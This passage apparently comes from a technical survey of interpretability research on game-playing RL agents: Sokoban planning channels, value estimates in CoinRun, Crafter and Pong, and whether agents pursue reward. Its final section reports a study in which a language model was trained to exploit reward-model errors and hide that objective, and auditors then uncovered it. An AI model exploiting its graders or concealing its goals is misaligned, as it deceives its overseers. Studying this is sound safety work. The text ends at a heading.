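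To measure this more broadly, the researchers collected the features that predicted a given concept correctly at least 80% of the time. At least one of these features was active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved a given shape, and in all the decisions that involved a given bucket. But the bucket features together produced many false positives. When at least one feature for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time.

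The autoencoder that Tan and colleagues trained was more likely to find such features than the one in the Heist study. They trained it to predict the agent's action as well as rebuild its activations, then labelled its features by the shape and bucket the agent chose, which make up the action. It also had at least 34 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, compared with four times in the Heist study. Tan and colleagues did not edit the features to see whether behaviour changed, so the features may correlate with the agent's choices without causing them.

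Game agents can therefore have dedicated features, shared ones or both, and having several targets may not determine which. The Heist study covers one game and one small network, and a larger network might solve the same game differently. Most of its results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. The gated regions appeared at other checkpoints too, but the roles of individual channels changed, so a list of important channels made at one point in training may not hold at another. The student calls replication in other games and networks the most critical next step, but nobody appears to have published such a replication yet.

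## What the Sokoban agent's plans show about its goal

Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban keep a plan from one move to the next. The maze and Heist agents choose each move from the current image, so researchers could look inside them for a marked destination but not for a lasting plan. In three studies, researchers read Sokoban agents' upcoming moves from their activations and changed those moves. In the most recent study, they also traced how the network computes the moves.

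A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a goal is the outcome those actions are meant to bring about. A satellite navigation device has both a route and a destination, so if a road closes, it finds another route to the same place. A driver who has only the directions "second left, then right at the church" has a plan but doesn't know the destination, and is lost if the road closes. A network that stored its next twenty moves could resemble either the device or the driver. To find out which, researchers have to see what happens to the plan when the board changes, or when they change the plan itself.

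### The game, its rewards and the network

In Sokoban, the agent walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four marked squares, called targets. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained an agent on 900,000 computer-generated levels for two billion steps. The reward was −0.1 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. An agent that finishes in 30 steps without pushing any box off a target gets 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. The trained agent solved 99.3% of the easiest test levels, and its average total reward on them was 10.52.

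Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's recurrent network, DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). All three studies centre on DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, for nine layers of computation in a row. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board, and their activations carry over to the next move, so this agent, unlike the maze agent, can continue a computation it began several moves earlier. "Model-free" means that nobody gave the network a model of the game for predicting the effects of its moves. Guez and colleagues found that it nevertheless solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move, as though it used the time to plan.

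### Reading the plan and changing it

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reported that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, looks a few moves ahead, but it did not investigate a wider ability to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) investigated that ability in its own DRC(3,3) agent, at about the same time as the 2024 study.

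The researchers trained probes to read two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is one of the four directions or "never". The answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended. Each probe took as input the 32 activations at a single square in a single layer and had just 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes trained on the raw board instead did far worse. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations to the input hardly helped, so the network stores its information about a square at that square.

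When the researchers drew the probe's outputs for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected chains from boxes to targets. With a similar probe, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

Next, Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these arrows. They built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the choice concerned the agent's own walk, and in the other half the route of a box. A probe gives each of its five answers a score by multiplying the activations g by a vector w, so adding the vector for one answer raises that answer's score:

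g′ = g + w

The researchers added the "never" vector at squares along the short route and the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by taking the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
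|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

At layer 3, the random vectors' success rates at changing the agent's route varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so some of them must have rerouted the agent quite often. The five sets of probe vectors had nearly the same success rates there.

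The researchers supplied only the first step of the longer route. The network filled in the rest, and when they decoded its plan four moves later, the plan followed the longer route. A network replaying a stored list of moves would have had no moves to follow after the edited step. But the edit changed only the agent's route and not its goal, because the agent delivered the same boxes to the same targets either way.

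The arrows also help explain why waiting benefits the agent. Bush and colleagues saved copies of their agent during the first 50 million steps of training. The probes became accurate over the same period in which the agent began to solve extra levels when made to wait.

### When the route closes

Bush and colleagues ran a test in Sokoban roughly similar to the psychologists' test of moving the water in a rat's maze. Partway through a level, they put a new wall across the route the network had planned. In all five examples they show, the network planned another route within a few steps, though walls had never appeared mid-level during its training.

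The researchers also removed walls to open up a shorter route. The plan changed in three of five examples, and in the other two the agent kept to the longer route. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. They chose these examples for illustration, so the counts are not success rates. Still, it is suggestive that the network replaced every blocked route, which would have kept the box from reaching its target, but sometimes kept a route that only added steps.

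Edited plans don't last either. On a nearly empty board, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's plan during the first four steps to impose a route for a box, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, the agent dropped that route and took a simpler one to the target.

When the researchers edited a box's planned direction on difficult levels, the box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases. The edits tended to fail when the new direction would have pushed the box into an obvious dead end. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any of them worked without creating a dead end. Some of that rise comes from having three attempts. The team also suspects that edits at a single square sometimes fail because the activations at other squares still conflict with them. Even so, the agent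 seems to correct changes that would stop it from finishing the level, which a static record of its planned moves could not do.

An agent with only action tendencies could behave this way if its tendencies covered every arrangement of walls and boxes, but it would have no use for arrows that reach 50 steps ahead. Under the no-goal account, edits would change individual moves without producing a coherent route to a new place. Edits to a few squares did produce a coherent new route, though the destination was unchanged, and even this fits that account badly.

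### Paying to think longer

Plans are often unfinished when a level begins. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The decoded plans became steadily more accurate over those passes.

They also built levels that the agent can make unsolvable by acting too soon. One box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target fills that target but permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. One would expect this if the network builds a path back from the far end of the corridor, and the path has to reach the mouth before the agent makes its first push.

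Outside such experiments, the agent cannot wait, because none of its four actions lets it stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walks in a cycle instead, returning to where it began without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 cycles on levels of medium difficulty, most of which started within the first five steps. Each step of a cycle reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and the completed cycle leaves the puzzle unchanged.

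The cycles coincide with unfinished plans. The researchers compared steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes, using the F1 score, which is high only when a probe finds most of the real box movements and raises few false alarms. The score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% elsewhere. During cycles it rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, against 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they made it wait for the same number of steps just as it was about to start a cycle, it then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

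To find out whether training encourages pacing, the team trained more agents that could also stand still. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1, and standing still carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1. The agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly the same. They had replaced walking in circles with a less penalized way of gaining time. The researchers conclude that most cycles are deliberate, though a few may be accidents.

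Pacing can increase the agent's total reward. Without discounting, a four-step cycle reduces the reward by 0.4, while a mistake that makes the level unsolvable loses the agent the reward of 10 for finishing. Pacing is therefore worthwhile if it prevents such a mistake in more than 1 in 25 levels. The discount factor in training was 0.97, so a four-step delay also shrinks all later rewards by about 11%, which makes the true threshold somewhat higher.

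An agent that pursued reward would accept this penalty whenever the extra thinking was worth it. But an agent that merely tended to circle while its plan was unfinished would do the same, and training would have strengthened that tendency because it led to more finished levels. The experiment with a lower penalty for waiting doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers changed the penalty before training. The result shows what training favoured, and the finished network receives no information about the size of the penalty. Another finding is weak evidence for habit. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was circling reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, and the team took this to suggest that the network does not represent whether it is circling. A network that weighed the penalty for taking more time against the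 benefit might be expected to represent this. However, a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the agent from the 2024 study and found that they could read most of its plan without probes. One channel might have high values at every square from which the agent will push a box down, and another at every square from which it will push one to the right. Twenty channels record box paths in this way, ten record the agent's path, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the next action, eight mostly mark target positions, and 21 have no meaning the team could identify.

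To test this division, they erased what a set of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the channels from the current observation, so the agent lost only that memory. Erasing the memory of the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the path channels outnumber the others, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Changing the values in the box-path channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases.

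Some of these channels hold moves for about the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. The separation matters when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

Filters that respond to boxes and targets start a path by activating a few squares of the path channels beside them, leading away from each box and toward each target. Other filters, which the team calls plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right, because that is where the box would be after the push. A mirror-image kernel extends fragments backwards from the targets. The kernels that let a path turn a corner are weaker, so the path continues straight until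 something blocks it. When a fragment growing from a box meets one growing from a target, the network has a complete route. The kernels contain part of the rules of movement, which the network learned without being given them.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the same kernels spread these back along the path. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, then continued up and along a wall to a dead end. Negative values from the dead end spread back and weakened the path as far as the junction, and the path then grew in the other direction and reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the dead end to be positive, the network kept the bad path and drew it through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same intervention stopped the network from weakening the path 85.1% of the time for long-term channels and 48.9% for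 short-term ones.

Often two good paths lead from the same box. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so a small difference between them grows. Suppose, as a simplification, that at every update each direction's value doubles and then loses the other direction's old value. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, they go to 0.54 and 0.48, then to 0.60 and 0.42, then to 0.78 and 0.24. After one more update, "right" is negative and only "down" remains active. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels in a level with two good paths, both paths stayed active.

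The agent's path follows from the boxes' paths. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so the agent channels copy the box channels with a shift of one square. They also compute the agent's route to a box. Other channels select the move for the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, and the last layers turn it into an action.

The team found the same kinds of channels, kernels and competition in four more networks trained from different random starting points. All of them use the DRC design, so a network without recurrence may work differently. The 2024 study found that a probe could read future box movements almost as well from a non-recurrent network, but nobody has traced that network's planning in comparable detail.

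This account also shows that the agent can fail a level while planning toward the right squares. The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it fails on long zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because its internal representation of the path weakens as the path gets longer. When the researchers strengthened the connections that maintain this representation by a factor of 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25.

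### What makes one path win

If the agent pursued reward, a path's strength should reflect the return the agent could expect from following it. Longer paths should be weaker, since each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and delays the rewards at the end. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the strengths do not capture the plan's length at all.

The agent usually takes the shorter path anyway, because the shorter path is usually finished first. The fragments grow by one square at each end per update, so a path of 7 squares is complete after four updates and one of 13 squares after seven. By then the shorter path has begun to suppress the longer one. The agent can therefore favor short paths without any part of the process needing to measure their length.

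The researchers tested this by setting the network's memory so that a path of 13 squares and a path of 7 squares to the same target each had two squares left to fill. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher values, and the agent took it. When the longer path had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, the agent took the shorter one. They conclude that the network values the plan closest to completion in this case. An agent that compared expected returns would have chosen the 7-square path both times. However, the test used one level and an artificial starting state, and a method that works well in normal play may fail in a state that the network would hardly ever reach by itself.

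Arbitrary differences in the weights also affect which plan the agent chooses. The "down" channels reinforce themselves more than the "right" channels do, which settles some ties. The team reports that moving the agent one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no reason they could find.

The network contains an estimate of return because it was trained with a value head. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a linear probe on the whole board's activations reproduced the value head's output almost perfectly. Probes on activations averaged over the board did nearly as well, but probes on single squares did much worse, and the team could not find separate values for separate plans. They think the successful probes probably count, indirectly, the squares the agent is going to step on, since that number almost fully determines the value.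 The later paper similarly conjectures that the value head itself probably counts active squares in the path channels, but it reports no direct test.

If the conjecture is right, the value estimate comes from the plan rather than the other way around. Nothing in the design passes the value head's output back to the layers that build the paths.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path strengths as resembling a value function, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network compares them to choose a path. On this basis, they claim to have settled whether mesa-optimizers exist, and they say this agent is one. Hubinger and colleagues introduced that term in the 2019 paper that raised the question, using it for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. A year before Taufeeque and colleagues made this claim, the 2024 study had concluded,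 with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value.

The later paper found rival plans and a mechanism for choosing between them, but no prediction of how good each plan would be. The claim that the agent is an optimizer therefore depends on how much an optimizer has to know about its options. On ordinary levels, the mechanism reliably favours short, feasible routes to the targets, as an optimizer would. On the level with the head start, it behaved like a rule of thumb. Either way, the agent has learned to assemble new routes to particular squares, which a collection of fixed responses would not explain.

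### Boxes on targets, or reward?

Targets are coloured squares in the observation, and they attract paths because certain filters respond to their colour. Bush and colleagues propose that the network evaluates a sequence of moves by whether it makes a feasible route for a box to a target. They tested this on boards unlike any in training. When boards had five or six boxes and as many targets, the network also planned routes for the extra boxes. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still connected boxes to targets, although some of these plans later faded, which they could not explain.

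A board without an agent offers no reward, because nobody can push the boxes. A network that accurately estimated the obtainable reward would have no reason to plan there, while one disposed to link boxes to targets would plan as usual. Planning on such a board therefore favours the proxy account, but only slightly, because the network had never encountered one and a learned estimate of reward could easily have been wrong.

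By the definition given earlier, changing a goal representation must redirect the agent's behaviour toward another target. The channels that mark target squares are the obvious candidates. The experiments above changed the route to a target, the walls around it or the strength of the connections, but did not move the marked targets. A direct test would be to raise a target channel's values at an empty square and see whether the agent plans a path backward from that square and delivers a box there. The maze agent passed a similar test when editing channel 55 sent it to an empty part of the maze. The Sokoban agent would probably pass too, because it replans flexibly, but its plans alone do not show that it would.

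It is harder to tell whether the agent's goal is to put boxes on targets or to get the reward for doing so. In training, a box on a target always earned reward, and the agent finished a level exactly when all four boxes were on targets. An agent with either goal would therefore aim for the same final arrangement on every ordinary level.

The step penalty is the only part of the reward that does not depend on where the boxes are, and the path strengths do not include it. An agent that cared about reward would care about wasted steps for their own sake. This agent takes short routes because of how its paths grow, and it will take a long route if that route is nearly complete. That fits a network that learned to deliver boxes to targets and picked up efficient habits in the process. It would also fit Redwood's suggestion that a reward-seeking agent could have most of its reasoning "cached",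 since choosing routes this way would rarely have reduced reward on ordinary training levels.

A sharper test would use levels with more targets than boxes, with each target marked to show how much reward it gives. The amounts would vary from level to level. If the agent pursued reward, its plans should favor paths from higher-reward targets over paths from nearer ones, even for combinations of marks and distances it never saw in training. If it pursued only getting boxes onto targets, the marks should make no difference. Because researchers already know which channels hold the paths, they could observe directly how the plan came to favor one target over another, before the agent moved a box.

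## Whether game agents represent expected reward and act on it

If the reward account is right, a trained agent should contain an estimate of expected return, and that estimate should influence what the agent does. Most of the game agents described so far contain one because their developers trained them with a value head. But in the Sokoban agent, the value head's output probably depends on the plan, and the strengths that decide between paths don't measure return. Researchers have examined value estimates more closely in agents that play CoinRun, the survival game Crafter and the table-tennis game Pong.

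### Two uses for a value estimate

Some agents choose actions by predicted return. In Q-learning, a network estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in situation s, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) describes DQN, an agent for Atari video games, as a method of this kind. MuZero, a later program that plays board games and Atari games, uses predicted rewards and values to search through possible moves before it acts. In both designs, raising the predicted value of an action makes the agent more likely to take it.

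In an agent trained with PPO, the value head outputs a single number, V(s), for the whole situation, and training uses this number as the baseline. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* explains that estimating value is essentially the whole problem in some approaches, while actor-critic methods use it to reduce noise. After training, a developer could delete the value head without changing how the agent acts.

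V(s) alone cannot rank actions. A value of 8.2 at a junction doesn't show whether left or right is better. To choose actions using V(s), the network would have to predict which state each action leads to and compare those states' values.

Predicted return could still influence the policy through the layers the two outputs share. Suppose the last shared layer contains the estimate, and the policy adds some multiple of it to each action's score. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Two actions with scores of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and adding 5 to both scores changes neither probability. The estimate therefore affects the choice only if it raises some scores more than others. For example, an agent might jump more readily when predicted return is low, which would be using expected reward without comparing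 how much reward each action brings.

The critic also affects what the policy learns. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that a critic with its own network tends to bias the policy's updates in ways that make the critic's predictions easier to learn. A value estimate can therefore shape an agent's behaviour during training even if the finished agent never uses it.

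### What raises and lowers the estimate in CoinRun

Much of this work goes back to *Understanding RL Vision* by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who trained a PPO agent on CoinRun for about two billion steps. The agent received a fixed reward for collecting the coin and no other reward, so the value head's output was in effect the probability of completing the level, discounted slightly for delay.

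To find out what this estimate depended on, the researchers measured how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to it. Their method, integrated gradients, raises all the activations together in small steps from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one changes the estimate at each step. The contributions sum to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation at zero.

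The layer they chose, the third of five convolutional layers, contained detectors for objects in the game. Coins usually raised the estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. But one buzzsaw detector raised it at one position and lowered it at an adjacent one. The team's best guess was that this came from collinearity, which also affected the regression on the maze agent's choices. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by two percentage points there, the network could add one point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, with much the same result.

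The estimate was occasionally wrong. The network once misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin, which raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step. In another case, it misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error changed what the agent did, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to how brief the errors were.

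They then made the agent blind to certain hazards by editing the weights that read the detectors' output. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
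| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard, but they did not blind the agent to it completely. When the researchers made the buzzsaws themselves invisible, the original network failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

The layer that Hilton and colleagues edited feeds both the policy and the value head. The experiment shows that the agent avoids buzzsaws because it detects them, but a lower predicted return may play no part in making it jump. Testing whether it does would require an edit that changed the predicted return but not the information about buzzsaws.

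A value estimate doesn't have to depend on the objects that bring reward. The researchers trained another agent on only 100 fixed levels, and it completed more than 99.9% of those but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, and the features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. They concluded that the network had probably memorized how much time remained until the end of each level.

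### The critic learned a proxy of its own

The first CoinRun study could not separate the value of the coin from that of its location because the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared their own agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they mapped which parts of the image influenced the estimates, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

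The policy had learned something different, since this was the agent that ran on through the permeable end wall. In a typical episode of that test, the value estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent that sought high predicted return would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept running right as the estimate fell. Langosco and colleagues describe the policy's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

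This is the clearest evidence that a game agent's actions can diverge from its own estimate of return. It is limited because neither the policy nor the critic had ever encountered the far side of an end wall, and the policy might follow the estimate more closely in familiar surroundings. But moving right and seeking high value lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so those levels cannot show whether it does.

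The result also makes the reward account harder to state. If the policy had followed the critic and stopped at the wall, researchers examining the network would have found an estimate of return controlling the agent's actions, as the reward account predicts. From its behavior, they would have concluded that the agent was pursuing the wall. Both descriptions would have been right, because the estimate itself relied on the wall. A Q-learning agent could make the same mistake, since it chooses actions by predicted return and will go to the wall if the wall raises that prediction.

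In Abel and Ho's terms, such a number would have the form of expected reward but refer to a proxy.

### A critic that learned when reward is available

A critic can learn a better estimate if training separates reward from the objects that often accompany it. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health rises or falls. One achievement is collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe, so during training the agent sometimes came across diamonds it couldn't collect.

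The researchers took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond of the episode and edited the observation to remove the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.61% of cases, the critic's value estimate was highest when both were present. The same pattern held in 87.67% of cases for iron and the stone pickaxe it requires, and the critic valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31%. This critic had learned to value the necessary tool as well as the diamond, whereas the CoinRun critic had not even learned to value the coin apart from its usual place.

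It had also learned a shortcut based on the agent's inventory, which is the best visible record of how many rewards the agent has already collected, since the agent has no memory. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories from early and late in the same episode, the estimate was lower with the late inventory than with the early one at both points in 89.1% of episodes. The shortcut is sometimes misleading. With stone in view, the estimate was typically lower if the agent had a wooden pickaxe than if it had none, even though it needs the pickaxe to collect the stone.

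The agent ended 69.0% of 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava. Lava kills it without a negative reward, while dying of hunger or thirst brings a reward of −0.1 for each point of health lost. Late in an episode, the agent may have little reward left to gain. If it loses a point of health and recovers it 20 steps later, the two rewards together are worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent's value estimate was negative in 71.84% of the situations just before it entered the lava. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent recognized that its health was about to decline and chose to end the episode.

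Training can also produce this behaviour in an agent that does not act on expected reward. Suppose the critic predicts a return of −0.2 and the agent happens to step into lava, so that the return is 0. The return is 0.2 higher than predicted, so the update makes stepping into lava more likely in similar situations. After billions of steps, the agent could learn to enter lava in situations where return is usually negative, without estimating the return when it does so.

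The 71.84% is also hard to judge by itself because the estimate stays near zero for most of a long episode, so negative values may be common at other late moments too. The researchers trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, which stopped ending episodes this way. Like the lower penalty for standing still in the Sokoban experiments, this changed what training favoured, so it doesn't show whether the first agent consulted an estimate. A more direct test would be to raise the predicted return inside the first agent when it stands beside lava and see whether it turns away.

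### Searching the policy network for value

A policy network could compute and use its own estimate of return even without a connection to the critic. Garcin and colleagues looked for information about value in PPO agents trained on the collection of games that includes CoinRun and the maze. They measured it with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compared agents whose policy and critic shared a network with agents that had a separate network for each.

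After the policy and critic were split into separate networks, the critic's activations contained 41% more information about value than the shared network's. The policy's activations contained 37% more, even though the policy was not trained to predict value. The policy's activations contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's contained 35% more.

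An imaginary assembly line from the same study helps explain the divergence. An inspector who has to accept or reject each part needs only two internal states, one for each decision. Predicting the total reward also requires knowing how many parts are left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that in shared networks generally, features that help with one task may be of little use for the other.

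The policy's information about value may therefore be a by-product. A maze agent that detects how close the cheese is also has information about the return, since reward is discounted less when the cheese is closer, but it may use the distance only to find its way. Mutual information cannot distinguish a network that estimates return from one that only contains facts from which return could be estimated.

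In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* (2024), Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for an estimate of value in agents that play Pong. To avoid needing labels from the value head, they adapted Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a concept using a relation the concept must satisfy. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a moment worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. The researchers recorded the networks' activations for both players' views of the same moments, then trained a probe to give opposite outputs for the two views. An extra training term stopped the probe from always outputting zero.

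The probe found something like value in the late layers of the critic, but in the policy network it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Like value, these features reverse when the players swap places, because a ball on one player's side is on the far side for the other. Reversal alone therefore cannot distinguish value from other features that share this property.

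A supervised probe trained on the value head's outputs could read value from the policy network, but the probe itself might compute that value by combining the ball's position and direction. Dumas and colleagues describe the project as an initial exploration and did not measure their probes' accuracy. The value head was also a poor source of training labels, since it predicted roughly even chances until the ball had passed the agent.

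A reader suggested constructing scenes in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances, to see whether the probe's output behaved as expected reward should. Robert Klassert, one of the team, had also planned to train probes on the returns that agents actually received in single-player games. The reader objected that it is hard to separate what happens from what the agent "thought" would happen. In CoinRun, for example, the critic still computes a high estimate at the end of the level when the coin is missing. A probe trained on actual returns would be fitted to a low value there and would miss that estimate.

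No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have edited a game-playing network's estimate of return and measured the effect on its actions. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents in *Represented but Not Used*. They found that when an agent chose a worse action, a probe could often still read the better action's higher value from the activations. Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects.

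### An agent designed to follow an internal score

An experiment similar to the missing one has been done on an agent that never receives a reward. Single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach one state, such as a place in a maze, using only records of where its own past actions led. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) investigates how such an agent explores before it first reaches the goal.

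The critic in this method turns each state s into a vector ψ(s), and each pair of a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a). Training makes φ(s, a) similar to the vectors of states that came later in the same episode and less similar to those of other states. An action's score is the similarity between its vector and that of the goal, g. When the agent has a fixed list of actions, it chooses among them with probability

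π(a | s, g) = exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(g) / τ) / Σ exp(φ(s, a′) · ψ(g) / τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. Suppose there are two actions with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and τ is 0.25. The scores differ by 0.5, which becomes 2 after division by τ, so the agent takes the first action 88% of the time. If an edit raised the second score to 0.9, the agent would take each action half of the time.

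Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how well the vectors align after training, an agent that maximizes this score also maximizes a return. The reward in this return, which nobody supplies from outside, is the similarity between the agent's current state and the goal, ψ(s) · ψ(g). Early in training, nearly every state is similar to the goal. The similarity then falls along paths that failed to reach the goal, so the agent goes somewhere new. Once the agent has reached the goal, the similarity rises along the successful route.

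The researchers tested whether the agent follows this internal reward. When they started it close to the goal, it went to the nearest region that its vectors represented as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. In a four-room maze, they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often and frequently detoured through the patch on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided the room and found other routes.

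Raising the estimated reward of an ordinary patch of floor drew the agent there, as the reward account predicts. For continuous movement, which the experiments used, the method trains a separate policy network to maximize the critic's score, so the edits probably worked at least partly through that training. The designers also built in the connection between score and action, whereas a PPO agent would have to learn one by itself. The case therefore shows what a positive result would look like, but it doesn't make one more likely in the maze or Sokoban agents.

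Bastankhah and colleagues found the same gap as in CoinRun between an internal score and what it was meant to track. Their agent went to places that its representations scored as similar to the goal, including some that were not the goal.

### Agents that can see or affect their reward

Tampering with reward would require an agent to change how the training program recorded its actions, and the agents in CoinRun, Crafter and Pong had no means to do so. The Crafter agent comes closest, because it can walk into lava, which stops all further rewards, including negative ones. But lava is part of the game, and the agent can learn to enter it as it learns any other move.

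Some agents receive a number that stands for reward. A decision transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, and one of its inputs is the return-to-go, the total reward from that moment to the end of the episode. During training this number comes from the recordings. When the agent acts, a person supplies the return they want it to achieve. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes how to divide such an agent's scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right into contributions from each input and each part of the network. Researchers can use this method to measure how the return-to-go affects each score. They can also change the return-to-go without changing what the agent sees in the game.

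A large effect would not show that the agent pursues reward, because the return-to-go works more like an instruction. A decision transformer that has learned its task well should play badly when given a low return-to-go. An agent that pursued reward would try to get a high return whatever number it was given.

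## What has been found inside language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the maze agent, a language model can have a concept of reward, because its training text describes exams, test suites, reward and the people who rate chatbots. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model can already represent what a grader is and what the grader would probably score highly.

A model can represent a grader without pursuing the grader's approval. Suppose a student who knows that her examiner prefers short answers writes short answers. She may want the marks, or she may simply write that way. If a new examiner prefers long answers and she switches to long ones, she probably wants the marks.

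Similar evidence would show whether a language model pursues approval. If removing the concept of a grader changes the model's behaviour, the behaviour depends on that concept, but the concept may only be a cue that triggers a habit. A model that pursues approval should also change its behaviour when its information about the grader changes, even if training never rewarded the new behaviour.

### A model that researchers trained to please its graders

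Researchers have trained at least one language model to meet this last condition. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model about errors in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's responses during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Afterwards the model also exploited errors it had only read about, which habits learned from the rewarded examples would not have included.

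Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it, and three of them uncovered its objective, using sparse autoencoders as well as the training data and the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that a language model can pursue its graders' approval and that investigators can find signs of this inside it, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

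### Features that predict reward

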